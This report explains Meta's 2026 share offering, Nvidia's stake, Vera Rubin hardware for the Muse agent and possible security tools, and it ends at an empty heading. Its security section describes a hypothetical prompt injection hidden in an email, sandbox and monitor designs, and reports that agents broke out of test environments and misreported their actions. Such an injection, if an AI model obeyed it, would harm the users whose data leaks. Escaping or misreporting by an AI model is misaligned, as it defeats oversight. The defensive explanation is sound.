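The three parts total $97.5 billion, $2.5 billion more than Meta first announced, because it enlarged the Class A sale. This total is a plan, and Meta may never raise most of it. *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) described the chip makers as buying into a sale of up to $95 billion, but only $37.5 billion was on offer in October. Meta could expect about $12.5 billion in cash within days, before fees, which is roughly an eighth of the headline figure.

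Even the October sales are a sharp change for Meta's shareholders. The company spent $26.2 billion buying back its own shares in 2025, according to Duprey, and nothing in the second and third quarters of 2026. Buybacks have the opposite effect to dilution because they reduce the number of shares.

### How the forward sale works

Meta sold the Class A shares through forward sale agreements, which fix a price for new shares now but let the company issue them and collect the money later. EconoTimes names the banks on the other side of these agreements as Morgan Stanley Capital Services and Goldman Sachs. The sale works roughly as follows:

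1. Meta agrees to deliver 40 million new shares to the two banks by 19 November 2027, at a price based on the $625 that investors pay.
2. The banks borrow 40 million existing Meta shares. The lenders in such deals are usually large holders, such as index funds, which earn a fee.
3. The underwriters, meaning the banks that handle the offering, sell the borrowed shares to investors for $25 billion. Meta gets nothing at this point.
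4. Until Meta delivers its new shares, the two banks owe 40 million shares to the lenders. They normally put up cash or other assets as security.
5. On one or more dates before the deadline, Meta issues the new shares to the banks, which pay it about $24.9 billion before expenses.
6. The banks pass the new shares to the lenders and so repay the loan.

The difference between $25 billion and $24.9 billion is probably the underwriters' fee, which would be around $2.50 a share.

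Investors who bought in October own ordinary Meta shares from the day the sale closes, and can't tell whether a particular share came from a lender. The total number of Meta shares doesn't rise until Meta issues the new ones, so most of the dilution for existing shareholders also comes later.

The banks take little risk on Meta's share price because they have already sold at $625 and Meta will supply the shares they owe. Whether Meta does better or worse than if it had waited to sell depends on the share price at settlement. If the shares trade at $500 then, Meta still gets about $622.50 each, or $4.9 billion more in total than they would be worth. If they trade at $800, it gives up about $7.1 billion.

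The final payment could differ somewhat from $24.9 billion. Forward agreements usually add interest for the time the company waits to be paid and subtract the dividends that the banks expect to owe the share lenders. Many also let the company choose a cash settlement, in which one side pays the other the difference between the agreed price and the market price. Meta would then issue no shares and never collect most of the $25 billion, but this seems unlikely because Meta says it plans to issue the shares.

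A forward sale suits a company that will need money later. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a committee of Meta's board, which wrote that the company "presently has sufficient capital resources for its current needs". Forwards let Meta fix the share price in October 2026, though it may not want the money until 2027. It can settle early if it needs the cash.

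### How the preferred stock converts

The depositary shares represent mandatory convertible preferred stock. Such stock pays a fixed dividend, often for three years, and then converts into common shares on a set date, whether or not holders want it to. The company never has to repay the $1,000, as it would with a bond.

The number of common shares holders receive depends on the share price around the conversion date. Meta's prospectus sets the actual dividend and conversion rates, but the example below uses terms fairly typical of such stock: a dividend of 6% a year, conversion after three years, a starting price of $625 and an upper price 20% higher, at $750. It leaves out the Class C dividend due in January 2027, which would normally change the conversion rates.

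Under these terms, a holder receives the most common shares if the price is $625 or lower. Each preferred share then converts into 1,000 ÷ 625 = 1.6 common shares, and each $50 depositary share into 0.08. The holder receives the fewest if the price is $750 or higher, when each preferred share converts into 1,000 ÷ 750 = 1.33 common shares and each depositary share into about 0.067. Between these prices, the number of shares varies so that each depositary share converts into $50 of common stock.

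| Meta's share price at conversion | Common shares per depositary share | Their value | Value of $50 invested in common shares at $625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.080 | $40 | $40 |
| $625 | 0.080 | $50 | $50 |
| $700 | 0.071 | $50 | $56 |
| $750 | 0.067 | $50 | $60 |
| $900 | 0.067 | $60 | $72 |

Holders of the preferred stock bear the whole loss if Meta's share price falls, as common shareholders do. They miss the first 20% of any rise and get five-sixths of the gain after that. In return, they collect dividends of $3 a year on each depositary share, or $9 over three years. In this example, the preferred stock returns more than common shares unless Meta's price rises by more than about 18%, ignoring the small dividend on common shares.

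Under these terms, Meta would pay $750 million a year in dividends and eventually issue between 16.7 million and 20 million common shares. It would issue the larger number if its share price did badly, which is when issuing new shares costs existing shareholders the most.

### Which shares did Nvidia buy?

The best evidence of what Nvidia got is Meta's filing of 26 October, which EconoTimes reported lists the chip makers' interest in buying up to $5 billion of stock under Class A common stock. *Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds that the interest was at the public price. If Nvidia bought on those terms, its $3 billion paid for 4.8 million Class A shares at $625 each.

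This isn't certain, because the filing allowed for each company to buy a different amount or nothing at all, and Nvidia didn't name the type of stock in its announcement. Nvidia may have bought depositary shares instead. If so, $3 billion would have paid for 60 million of them at $50 each.

| | Class A shares (probable) | Depositary shares (possible) |
|---|---|---|
| Number for $3 billion | 4.8 million | 60 million |
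| Part of that offering | 12% | 24% |
| Votes | One per share | Normally none, except in special cases such as missed dividends |
| Income per year | About $10 million | $180 million, assuming a 6% dividend |
| Common shares after conversion | Already common shares | 4.0 to 4.8 million, on the assumed terms |
| When Meta gets Nvidia's cash | By 19 November 2027 | At closing, expected on 29 October 2026 |

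Class A shares bring in little income because Meta pays a low dividend. It paid $1.36 billion on all its shares in the third quarter, and Nvidia's part of that would have been about $2.6 million.

A mixture of the two types is also possible, but neither company has mentioned one.

Large American investors, including Nvidia, have to publicly report their holdings of US-listed shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission after each quarter. The report due by mid-February 2027 should show how many Class A shares Nvidia held at the end of December, unless it had sold them by then.

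### Can Nvidia sell its shares?

Neither company appears to have announced any limit on when Nvidia can sell its Meta shares. In the US, an ordinary investor who buys shares in a registered public offering can usually resell them immediately. Stricter rules apply to anyone who controls the issuer, but Nvidia's stake is far too small to give it control of Meta.

Nvidia may still have signed a lock-up, a private promise to hold the shares for some months. Lock-ups are common when a company sells shares directly to a strategic partner, often at a negotiated price, but less common for buyers in a public offering who pay the same price as everyone else. Without one, Nvidia could in principle have sold its whole stake within days. It has a commercial reason not to, since a quick sale would look bad after announcing closer cooperation.

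### When does Nvidia's money reach Meta?

If Nvidia bought Class A shares, it paid the underwriters at closing, and the money went to the banks on the other side of the forward sale. Meta gets an equivalent amount, about $2.99 billion after the fee, only when it settles the forward sale agreement. Meta doesn't collect Nvidia's money separately from anyone else's, so if it settles in several steps, Nvidia's money won't arrive on any particular date.

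If Nvidia instead bought depositary shares, Meta received the money when the sale closed. Earnings Feed lists a large Form 8-K from Meta on 29 October, the expected closing date. This is another sign that the sale closed on time, because companies often file the final contracts for an offering in this form.

The difference in timing could matter to the debate over circular financing, since Meta can't spend money from the share sale on Nvidia's chips until it receives that money. But Meta has plenty of other cash it can use to buy chips while it waits.

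### How much of Meta does Nvidia own?

Nvidia's 4.8 million shares would be about 0.19% of Meta's roughly 2.55 billion Class A and Class B shares, giving it a claim on the same percentage of Meta's profits.

4,800,000 ÷ 2,550,000,000 = 0.0019

Nvidia's percentage of the votes is even smaller because Class B shares carry ten votes each and Class A shares carry one. According to Meta's information statement, seven holding companies tied to Zuckerberg own 315,826,951 Class B shares, which carry about 56.1% of the votes. Those shares have 3.16 billion votes, so the total must be about 5.63 billion. Nvidia's 4.8 million votes are 0.085% of that.

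Nvidia therefore can't win or block a shareholder vote. Even in a close vote, it would need allies holding hundreds of times as many shares to change the result, and votes at Meta are rarely close because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the voting power.

A small investor can still gain influence by contract, for example through a board seat, access to internal information, or a veto over a sale of the company. Neither Nvidia nor Meta has announced any such rights. Nvidia's announcement has only one sentence about the investment, and buyers in a public offering normally all get the same rights. An unpublished agreement is possible, but Meta would usually have to disclose a new director within days.

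### Class C shares and Zuckerberg's control

The Class C shares due on 19 January 2027 will have no votes but should otherwise represent much the same claim on the company as Meta's other shares. Each shareholder will receive one Class C share for every Class A or Class B share they hold. Meta has agreed with Zuckerberg to distribute them within five business days, by 26 January.

The Class C distribution works like a two-for-one stock split. If a Class A share is worth $625 the day before, its owner will then have one Class A and one Class C share, worth about $312.50 each if investors place no value on Class A's voting rights. Nvidia would have 4.8 million of each if it still owns its Class A shares on the record date, and its votes and part of the profits would not change. Class C shares might trade slightly below Class A shares. Meta is giving them to all shareholders partly to create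 an active market from the start, which should keep that discount small.

The new class of shares is mainly meant to let Meta raise money without reducing Zuckerberg's voting power. He controls about 60.6% of the votes, according to Rijo, while the seven holding companies have 56.1%. He told the board's special committee that he would not support a significant equity financing that reduced his voting power. Since he can decide who sits on Meta's board, the directors had little chance of raising a large sum from new voting shares against his wishes. The committee met 33 times over eight months before agreeing to the plan.

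Zuckerberg's majority was not in immediate danger, though. The table below estimates what would happen to it if Meta raised money by selling only Class A shares at $625 and he kept all his shares.

| Amount raised from Class A shares | New votes | Zuckerberg's part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60.6% |
| $37.5 billion | 60 million | 60.0% |
| $97.5 billion | 156 million | 59.0% |
| $300 billion | 480 million | 55.8% |
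| $750 billion | 1.2 billion | 50.0% |

Even the full $97.5 billion would have reduced Zuckerberg's share of the vote by less than two percentage points, so Class C makes more sense as preparation for much larger sales. Rijo reported that in May Meta's management showed the board forecasts of the company raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, though not necessarily all from shares. Zuckerberg would also lose votes if he sold or gave away his own shares, so his majority might not have lasted as long as the table suggests.

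The October sale slightly reduces Mark Zuckerberg's voting power, to about 60.0% once Meta has issued all the shares, including those from the preferred stock. Meta probably accepted this because it couldn't yet sell Class C shares. Management had wanted those shares ready by the end of 2026, but they will be less than three weeks late.

If Meta later uses the whole at-the-market program at about $312.50 a share, it will sell 192 million Class C shares. Nvidia's claim on profits would then fall from about 0.19% to 0.18%, and its share of the votes would stay the same. Zuckerberg's claim on profits would shrink in the same proportion, but he would lose no votes. The main objection to non-voting stock is that the person who controls the company bears only a small part of the loss if it spends the money badly. Zuckerberg's holding companies own about an eighth of Meta's shares, so they would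 still bear about an eighth of any loss. Their stake is worth around $200 billion, which gives him a strong incentive to spend well, but other shareholders would bear most of the loss and could not outvote him.

The committee also worried that Zuckerberg could sell his new Class C shares and still keep control. Meta and Zuckerberg therefore signed a Founder Alignment Agreement, which restricts 80% of the Class C shares he receives. For each restricted share he sells, he generally has to also sell a voting share or convert a Class B share into a Class A share. For example, if he sold 1,000 restricted shares and converted 1,000 Class B shares, he would lose 9,000 votes.

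Zuckerberg can still freely sell the other 20% of his Class C shares. For the seven holding companies, that is about 63 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the October price. The agreement also releases another 2.5% of his Class C shares from the restriction each quarter, as long as he keeps working full-time as a Meta executive or as executive chair of the board. At that rate, the restrictions on the remaining 80% would end after eight years.

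Zuckerberg could then sell all the Class C shares he received in January 2027 without losing any votes. If nothing else changed, his holding companies would own about 6% of Meta's shares but still have 56% of the votes. The agreement gives him a reason to stay at Meta, since only quarters in which he stays count toward the release, but it does much less to keep his financial stake in line with his control over the long run.

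### What is Nvidia's stake worth now?

Nvidia had lost about 10% on its Meta shares by 20 November, less than a month after the sale. Earnings Feed lists a price of $560.84 for that day, $64.16 below what Nvidia paid. If Nvidia held 4.8 million shares, its paper loss was about $308 million.

The offering price looked low by recent standards. A week before the sale, Meta's chief operating officer, Javier Olivan, sold some shares at an average of $707.20 (Griffin, 2026, *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) COO Javier Olivan Sells 946 Shares of Stock*), and Nvidia paid about 12% less.

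| Date (2026) | Price of a Class A share | Value of 4.8 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October, Olivan's sale | $707.20 | $3.39 billion |
| 26 October, offering price | $625.00 | $3.00 billion |
| 19 November, close | $596.22 | $2.86 billion |
| 20 November, close | $560.84 | $2.69 billion |

More than half of Nvidia's loss came on the last day in the table, when Meta's shares fell 5.9%. It is hard to judge the investment from a few weeks of prices, and a similar rise could erase the loss just as quickly. The $308 million loss is also small for Nvidia, which takes in that much revenue in about six hours. It will still count in Nvidia's reported profit, because American accounting rules require companies to include price changes in most listed shares they own, even if they haven't sold any.

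If Nvidia holds depositary shares, dividends could reduce or erase its loss. On the assumed terms above, conversion at $560.84 would give it shares worth the same $2.69 billion, but it would also have collected $540 million in dividends over the three years, for an overall gain of about $230 million.

The fall in Meta's share price has so far benefited Meta. Its forward agreements entitle it to about $622.50 a share, so as of 20 November it was due to receive about $2.5 billion more for the 40 million shares than their market value. When the Class C shares are issued in late January 2027, the Class A price will fall by about half, so the price to compare with the $625 offering price will then be that of one Class A and one Class C share combined.

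## What would Vera Rubin hardware change for Muse?

Vera Rubin should let Meta serve more Muse users with the same amount of electricity, but it is hard to say how many more. Published comparisons with Nvidia's previous generation show gains ranging from less than 2 times to 30 times, and Nvidia was involved in nearly all of those comparisons. The companies have not disclosed how many Vera Rubin systems Meta will buy, when it will install them or what it will pay.

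### The parts of the platform

Nvidia sells Vera Rubin mainly in racks, cabinets of servers that work together as one computer. The main version, called NVL72, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. Huang launched the platform in January 2026 as a set of chips that Nvidia had designed together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. The parts that matter most for Muse are these:

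| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | Runs the AI model |
| Vera CPU | Runs ordinary software, such as a web browser |
| NVLink | Connects the GPUs inside a rack |
| Spectrum-X Ethernet | Connects racks to each other |
| BlueField-4 | Handles network traffic, storage and security, which frees the other processors for their own work |

BlueField-4 is a small computer that combines a 64-core CPU with a network card, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*.

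Inside a rack, each Rubin GPU can exchange 3 terabytes of data a second with the others. Its connection to the rest of the data center is almost seven times slower, at 0.45 terabytes a second, so engineers try to keep all the pieces of a large model within one rack.

The table below compares Nvidia's current figures for Vera Rubin with figures for Blackwell. The Blackwell figures for single GPUs come from CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, and those for the CPU link and CPU memory come from the technical comparison *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). A petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.

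| | Blackwell generation | Vera Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic per GPU | 10 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 3.5× |
| Memory per GPU | 192 GB | 288 GB | 1.5× |
| Memory speed per GPU | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4× |
| NVLink speed per GPU | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 1.7× |
| Link between CPU and GPUs | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 2× |
| CPU memory per rack | 17 TB | Up to 54 TB | 3× |

Nvidia advertises a larger, fivefold gain in arithmetic speed, based on 50 petaflops per Rubin GPU. But it labels that figure "sparse", which means the chip skips some of the calculations. Nvidia appears to be comparing it with the 10 petaflops a Blackwell GPU reaches without skipping any. When neither chip skips calculations, the gain is 3.5 times.

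Nvidia has also lowered two of the speeds it promised in January, cutting memory speed by 13% from 22 TB/s and NVLink speed by 17% from 3.6 TB/s. Hashrate Index and CUDO Compute still list the January figures.

Arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how well a chip runs agents. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Li also considers a chip's memory and its links to other chips.

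### How a Muse request would pass through it

Meta hasn't explained how it would divide Muse's work between these parts. For a request like the weekend in Chicago, the likely route is:

1. The user's message reaches the data center, where a BlueField-4 processor directs it to the user's virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine, running on a Vera CPU, adds the message to the text so far and sends it over Spectrum-X to a rack of GPUs.
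3. The Rubin GPUs read the text. A large model takes up many GPUs, which pass intermediate results to each other through NVLink.
4. The GPUs write the next instruction, such as opening a travel site, one token at a time.
5. The instruction goes back to the Vera CPU, where a browser loads the page. Meanwhile, the GPUs work on other users' requests.
6. The text of the page goes to the GPUs, and the cycle repeats until Muse needs the user's approval.

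An agent's session can involve hundreds of such calls to the model, according to Nvidia. Small delays therefore add up. Saving half a second on each of 200 calls would shorten the task by 100 seconds.

Memory speed matters most in step 4. To write one token, a GPU must read the model's weights from its memory. Suppose a model has 50 billion weights of 4 bits each, or 25 GB. A Blackwell GPU can read those weights at most 320 times a second, and a Rubin GPU 768 times. These are also the maximum tokens per second for one user on one GPU, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

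The browsers in step 5 may need only about 2,000 Vera CPUs for 10 million users, based on the earlier guess of 174,000 processor cores and 88 cores per CPU. Nvidia sells racks that contain only Vera CPUs, so Meta could add capacity for browsers without buying more GPUs.

### What could the joint engineering involve?

In the October release, Meta and Nvidia promise "optimizations across workflows" without naming a technique. Four methods commonly used to run large models would suit Muse, but the companies have not confirmed that their joint work uses any of them.

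One is lower-precision arithmetic, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight instead of 4, the model in the example would take up 50 GB, and a GPU could generate only half as many tokens a second. Rubin also does arithmetic twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Rounding the weights could make the answers worse, and an agent that misreads a price or a date could book the wrong flight, so engineers have to test each model at lower precision before using it that way.

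Batching means handling many users' requests together. A GPU that has read the weights once can use them to write the next token for 100 users instead of one. The disadvantage is that each user waits longer. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two test results for Vera Rubin:

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user | Wait for the first token (nine in ten requests) |
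|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | Up to 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | Up to 9.2 seconds |

The large batch produces about 60 times as much in total, but each user gets a fifth of the speed. Muse may suit large batches better than a chatbot does, because people can close the app while Muse works. Someone watching it search for hotels will be less patient.

A third method is to separate prompt reading from answer writing. Reading depends mostly on a GPU's arithmetic speed, whereas writing depends mostly on its memory speed. If the same GPUs do both, one user's long web page can delay other users' answers. Nvidia's Dynamo software assigns the two jobs to different GPUs, as Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* explains. The intermediate results must then move between the two groups, which is one use for fast links.

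Muse could also reuse stored context, the saved intermediate results, which would cut the tokens it reads in the Chicago example from 525,000 to 50,000. At 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure that varies a lot between models, those 50,000 tokens would need 5 GB of memory. After loading the 25 GB model, a Rubin GPU would have room for 52 such tasks at once and a Blackwell GPU for 33.

Longer tasks need much more memory. In a recent test of agent sessions, the median text length grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, according to Nvidia (2026). At that length, the same Rubin GPU could hold only 13 tasks.

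Vera Rubin's larger CPU memory could help here. While Muse waits for a web page or for a user's approval, the system can move the stored context out of the GPU and bring it back later. At the speeds Nvidia lists, moving 5 GB would take about 6 milliseconds each way. A rack with 54 TB of CPU memory could hold 5 GB of context for each of over 10,000 tasks if it stored nothing else.

Better software can improve performance as much as new chips do. Nvidia reported in April that one GB300 system, which uses the later version of Blackwell, produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens as it had six months earlier, with the same hardware and power. If the joint work achieves a similar gain for Muse, Meta could benefit on Nvidia chips it already owns, before it installs any Vera Rubin racks.

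### How large are the gains?

The best public evidence comes from MLPerf, a set of tests managed by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for review. This review makes MLPerf results more reliable than advertised figures, but Nvidia still chooses how to set up its machines and which results to publicize.

Nvidia's most impressive figure for Vera Rubin comes from its own measurements. In August, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an article on Nvidia's blog, reported up to 30 times the output of GB300 for the same power on coding agents. In November, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reported a gain of more than 10 times on MLPerf's new test for agents, which is still large but only about a third of the August figure.

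The November comparison used Kimi K3, a large open model, and required each system to deliver at least 50 tokens a second to every user. Vera Rubin handled 1,024 requests at once on 32 GPUs, while GB300 handled 48 requests on 48 GPUs. GB300 therefore served only one request per GPU and gained little from batching. If users accepted slower answers, GB300 could handle more requests at once, and Vera Rubin's lead would probably shrink. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but Vera Rubin's was still provisional when Nvidia published it.

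Other tests show much smaller gains. On DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, NVIDIA's *AI Inference* lists 1,183,327 tokens a second for 72 Rubin GPUs and 2,705,130 for 288 GB300 GPUs. That makes Rubin 1.75 times as fast as GB300 per GPU. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian report on the same round of tests, puts Vera Rubin's advantage at 95%.

vLLM (2026), an open-source project that makes software for running models, found a gain of 7.8 times per GPU on another agent test. It wrote up the result jointly with Nvidia and compared Vera Rubin with GB200, the earlier version of Blackwell. A comparison with GB300 would probably have shown a smaller gain.

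| Test | Compared with | Gain | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents, per unit of power | GB300 | Up to 30× | Nvidia's own measurement |
| Kimi K3 agents, per unit of power | GB300 | 11× | MLPerf, provisional |
| AgentX agents, per GPU | GB200 | 7.8× | vLLM with Nvidia |
| Model that reads images and text | GB300 | Up to 3.7× | MLPerf |
| Training, per GPU | GB300 | Up to 2× | MLPerf |
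| DeepSeek-R1, per GPU | GB300 | 1.75× | MLPerf |

Muse's workload is closer to the agent tests than to the others, because Muse works through long tasks with many calls. But those tests cover coding and office work, and Meta runs its own models, so the gain for Muse could be quite different. If Meta uses a small model for most of Muse's steps, tests on a model as large as Kimi K3 may be of little use for estimating Muse's costs.

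Meta also needs computing power to train the Muse models. Nvidia (2026) reported that Vera Rubin trained models up to twice as fast per GPU as GB300 in MLPerf's November results. On its product page, Nvidia projects that Vera Rubin would need a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 to train a very large model. The two figures use different baselines and different models, and only the first comes from a test.

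### Why performance per watt matters

A data center has a limited supply of electricity, and a new grid connection or power plant can take years. Once a site uses all its power, Meta can increase its output only by getting more from each unit of energy. Energy is measured in joules, and one watt is one joule per second, so:

tokens per second = power in watts × tokens per joule

In the Kimi K3 test, the GB300 system produced 2,210 tokens a second from 60 kilowatts, or 0.037 tokens per joule. Vera Rubin produced 41,414 tokens a second from 100.89 kilowatts, or 0.41 tokens per joule.

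A site that can supply 100 megawatts to its servers would produce 3.7 million tokens a second with GB300 and 41 million with Vera Rubin. The test counts only the tokens that a model writes. If these make up a tenth of the 2.5 trillion tokens a day estimated earlier for Muse, Meta would need about 2.9 million a second.

| System | Tokens per joule | Output of a 100 MW site | Power needed for Muse |
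|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 0.037 | 3.7 million tokens per second | 79 MW |
| Vera Rubin, if it only doubles efficiency | 0.074 | 7.4 million tokens per second | 39 MW |
| Vera Rubin, as in the Kimi K3 test | 0.41 | 41 million tokens per second | 7 MW |

These figures are not forecasts, because Muse runs on different models and its demand is uncertain. Still, the difference between 79 and 7 megawatts would matter even to a company building several sites of over a gigawatt each. With a hundred times as many users, or a billion, Muse would need 7.9 gigawatts with GB300 and 0.7 gigawatts with Vera Rubin.

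A faster GPU doesn't always save power, though. In the Kimi K3 test, Vera Rubin drew about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU, including the rest of the system, and GB300 drew 1.25 kilowatts. At those rates, Rubin has to be about 2.5 times as fast as GB300 to match its performance per watt. It was only 1.75 times as fast on DeepSeek-R1, but the published figures for that test don't include power, so the saving there could be small or even negative.

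### Lower costs, higher spending

The companies also want to lower total cost of ownership, or what a system costs over its life. Nvidia doesn't publish a price for Vera Rubin, so the example below uses invented prices for two racks that each last five years. The older one draws 120 kilowatts and the newer one 240, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| | Older rack | Newer rack |
|---|---|---|
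| Purchase | $4.0 million | $8.0 million |
| Electricity | $0.4 million | $0.8 million |
| Cooling, space and upkeep | $0.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Total cost of ownership | $5.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Output, relative to the older rack | 1 | 3 |
| Cost per unit of output | $5.0 million | $3.3 million |

In this example, the newer rack costs twice as much but produces three times as many tokens, so each token costs a third less. If it produced only twice as many, Meta would save nothing per token. Electricity is only 8% of the total cost, so performance per watt matters less for the power bill than for how many tokens Meta can produce at a site with limited power.

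Nvidia claims on its product page that Vera Rubin's cost per token is a tenth of GB200's. In August, Koparkar put it at one thirty-fifth of GB300's. Outsiders can't check either figure for Meta without knowing what Meta pays, and Nvidia could keep part of the benefit by charging more for the new racks.

Meta's total spending could rise even if each token becomes cheaper. If Muse moved to the newer rack and used twice as many tokens, Meta would spend a third more on them. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency increases total use of a resource. That seems likely here because Meta has not yet launched Muse worldwide, and a cheaper agent could also do more for each user.

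Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Across the industry, buyers got more capacity from each unit of computing power and still bought far more of it. Nvidia can therefore sell Meta more efficient chips without expecting Meta to spend less.

### What did October add to the February agreement?

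The February 2026 agreement already included most of the hardware in the October release. It covered millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs and continued Meta's use of the Grace CPU, Vera's predecessor. It also raised the possibility of using Vera CPUs on a large scale in 2027.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | "Millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs over several years | Meta "intends to expand" its use of Vera Rubin |
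| CPUs | Grace, with large-scale use of Vera possible in 2027 | Meta "intends to expand" its use of Vera |
| Spectrum-X | Meta had adopted it across its infrastructure | Meta "will also deploy" it |
| BlueField-4 | Not in Meta's announcement | Meta "will also deploy" it |
| Joint engineering | Models for Meta's main workloads | Muse and the Muse models |
| Hardware price | None given | None given |

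BlueField-4, which Meta didn't mention in February, looks like the only new hardware. The plan for Vera CPUs may be slightly firmer, since the companies now connect them to "next-generation AI agents".

The February figure of "millions" is already very large. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, so one million would need 2.5 gigawatts. Meta may find it harder to provide the power and buildings for that many chips than to order them.

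### Is Muse running on Vera Rubin yet?

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that Muse runs on Vera Rubin. Lilly's (2026) article is headlined "NVIDIA Bets $3 Billion On Meta As Muse AI Moves To Vera Rubin", but in the text Lilly reports only that Muse already runs on Nvidia equipment, which could be Blackwell or older, and that Meta intends to use more of it.

The new racks exist in large numbers. Nvidia announced on 17 November that Vera Rubin NVL72 had shipped, but didn't name the buyers. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that the platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. That quarter ended a day before the Meta announcement, so the announcement can't have caused those sales.

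Meta may well be among the first buyers. Bloomberg estimated in February that Meta accounts for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue, and the same share of $20 billion would be $1.8 billion. But Nvidia may have delivered to other customers first, and new racks need power, cooling and testing before they can run anything. Meta could also use the racks first to train models or choose ads, and run Muse on chips from other suppliers.

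## Which security measures are the companies considering?

Meta and Nvidia are considering two tools that could help secure Muse. OpenShell restricts what an AI agent can reach, and Sentry monitors the agent from a separate chip. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have said that Meta uses either tool with Muse. Muse already has its own versions of most of OpenShell's controls, so Sentry would probably add more than OpenShell would.

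### What can go wrong

Suppose a user asks Muse to summarize the morning's email. One message contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The user can't see this text, but the model reads it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a model receives the user's request and the contents of the email as one long text, and can't reliably separate the user's instructions from the sender's.

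Broad permissions make such an attack worse. If the user had let Muse only read email, the hidden text couldn't have made Muse forward anything from that account. Private data can also leak without an attacker, for example if Muse mentions a friend's illness in a party invitation. And an agent can make a mistake, such as booking a flight for the wrong weekend.

Meta accepts that some risks will remain. In *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, Sheasha (2026) wrote that Muse "can and will still make mistakes" and that attackers will sometimes reach it through the data it reads. Meta pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting security flaws in Muse, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

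### What OpenShell does

OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to everything outside it. Nvidia's *Architecture*, part of the OpenShell documentation, explains that the sandbox has only one network connection, to a separate program called the supervisor. The supervisor checks each request against a written policy and opens the real connection only if the policy allows it. If the supervisor disconnects, the sandbox freezes the agent.

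| What the agent wants to use | OpenShell's control | Can the rules change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Only folders and files that the policy lists | No |
| Operating system functions | No administrator rights, and a block on dangerous functions | No |
| Network | Only approved destinations | Yes |
| Passwords and keys | The agent holds a placeholder, and the supervisor adds the real one for approved destinations | Yes |

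The organization that runs the agent sets these rules. An agent can propose a change to its network rules, but a component called the policy prover first works out mathematically what the change would allow. If it finds a risky new permission, such as using a password at a new site, a person must review the change. Nvidia (2026) says the prover also checks that permissions stay within limits set by the organization.

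This arrangement fits a company that runs agents for its own staff better than it fits Muse, where millions of people each decide what their agent may do. Meta would presumably have to set the maximum permissions itself and turn each user's choices into a policy.

### What Sentry adds

By September, several AI labs had reported that agents had broken out of their test environments and that some of the agents had misreported what they did, according to Nvidia (2026). An agent that takes over the computer it runs on may also be able to switch off the security software there or change its records.

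Sentry therefore runs on BlueField-4, a separate processor on the only path between the agent and its AI model. Nvidia (2026) describes two main parts, DOCA Tower, which decrypts the agent's traffic and checks its requests against rules, and DOCA Argus, which reads the memory of the environment the agent runs in. Specialized AI models also monitor the agent's behavior for changes.

Sentry keeps records designed to reveal any tampering. The records link an agent's exchanges with the model to the tools it used and the policy decisions on its requests. Nvidia says that if an agent breaks the rules, Sentry can isolate it within milliseconds. The records can then go to the operator's security systems for staff to investigate.

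Staff could not look at every alert if Meta used Sentry for all of Muse. If 10 million users each ran five tasks a day, with 20 model calls per task, Sentry would check a billion calls a day. If it wrongly flagged one call in 10,000, it would raise 100,000 false alarms a day. With today's roughly 2.5 million daily users, it would still raise 25,000. Meta would have to let software handle most alerts, and Muse would stop in the middle of harmless tasks for some users.

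### How one email might pass through both

The following example is hypothetical, since Meta has not described such a setup. Muse has booked the weekend in Chicago and needs to email the hotel about a late arrival.

1. Muse runs in an OpenShell sandbox and sends the text so far to the model. The request passes through BlueField-4, where Sentry checks and records it.
2. The model writes an instruction to send the email. Muse shows the draft to the user, who approves it.
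3. Muse tries to connect to the user's email service. The sandbox identifies the program behind the request and passes the request to the supervisor.
4. The supervisor checks the policy. If the user has only allowed Muse to read email, it refuses.
5. If the policy allows sending, the supervisor replaces the placeholder with the real credential and opens the connection.
6. Sentry adds the policy decision to its record. If something looks wrong, it can isolate Muse and alert Meta's security staff.

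The forwarded bank statement could take almost the same route, through the same email service and with the same permission to send, so a policy that only lists approved services would allow it. Sentry's models might detect a financial document going to a stranger, but detection could also fail. The best chance of stopping it may be the approval in step 2, which works only if the user reads the address before tapping "yes".

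### What the tools cannot settle

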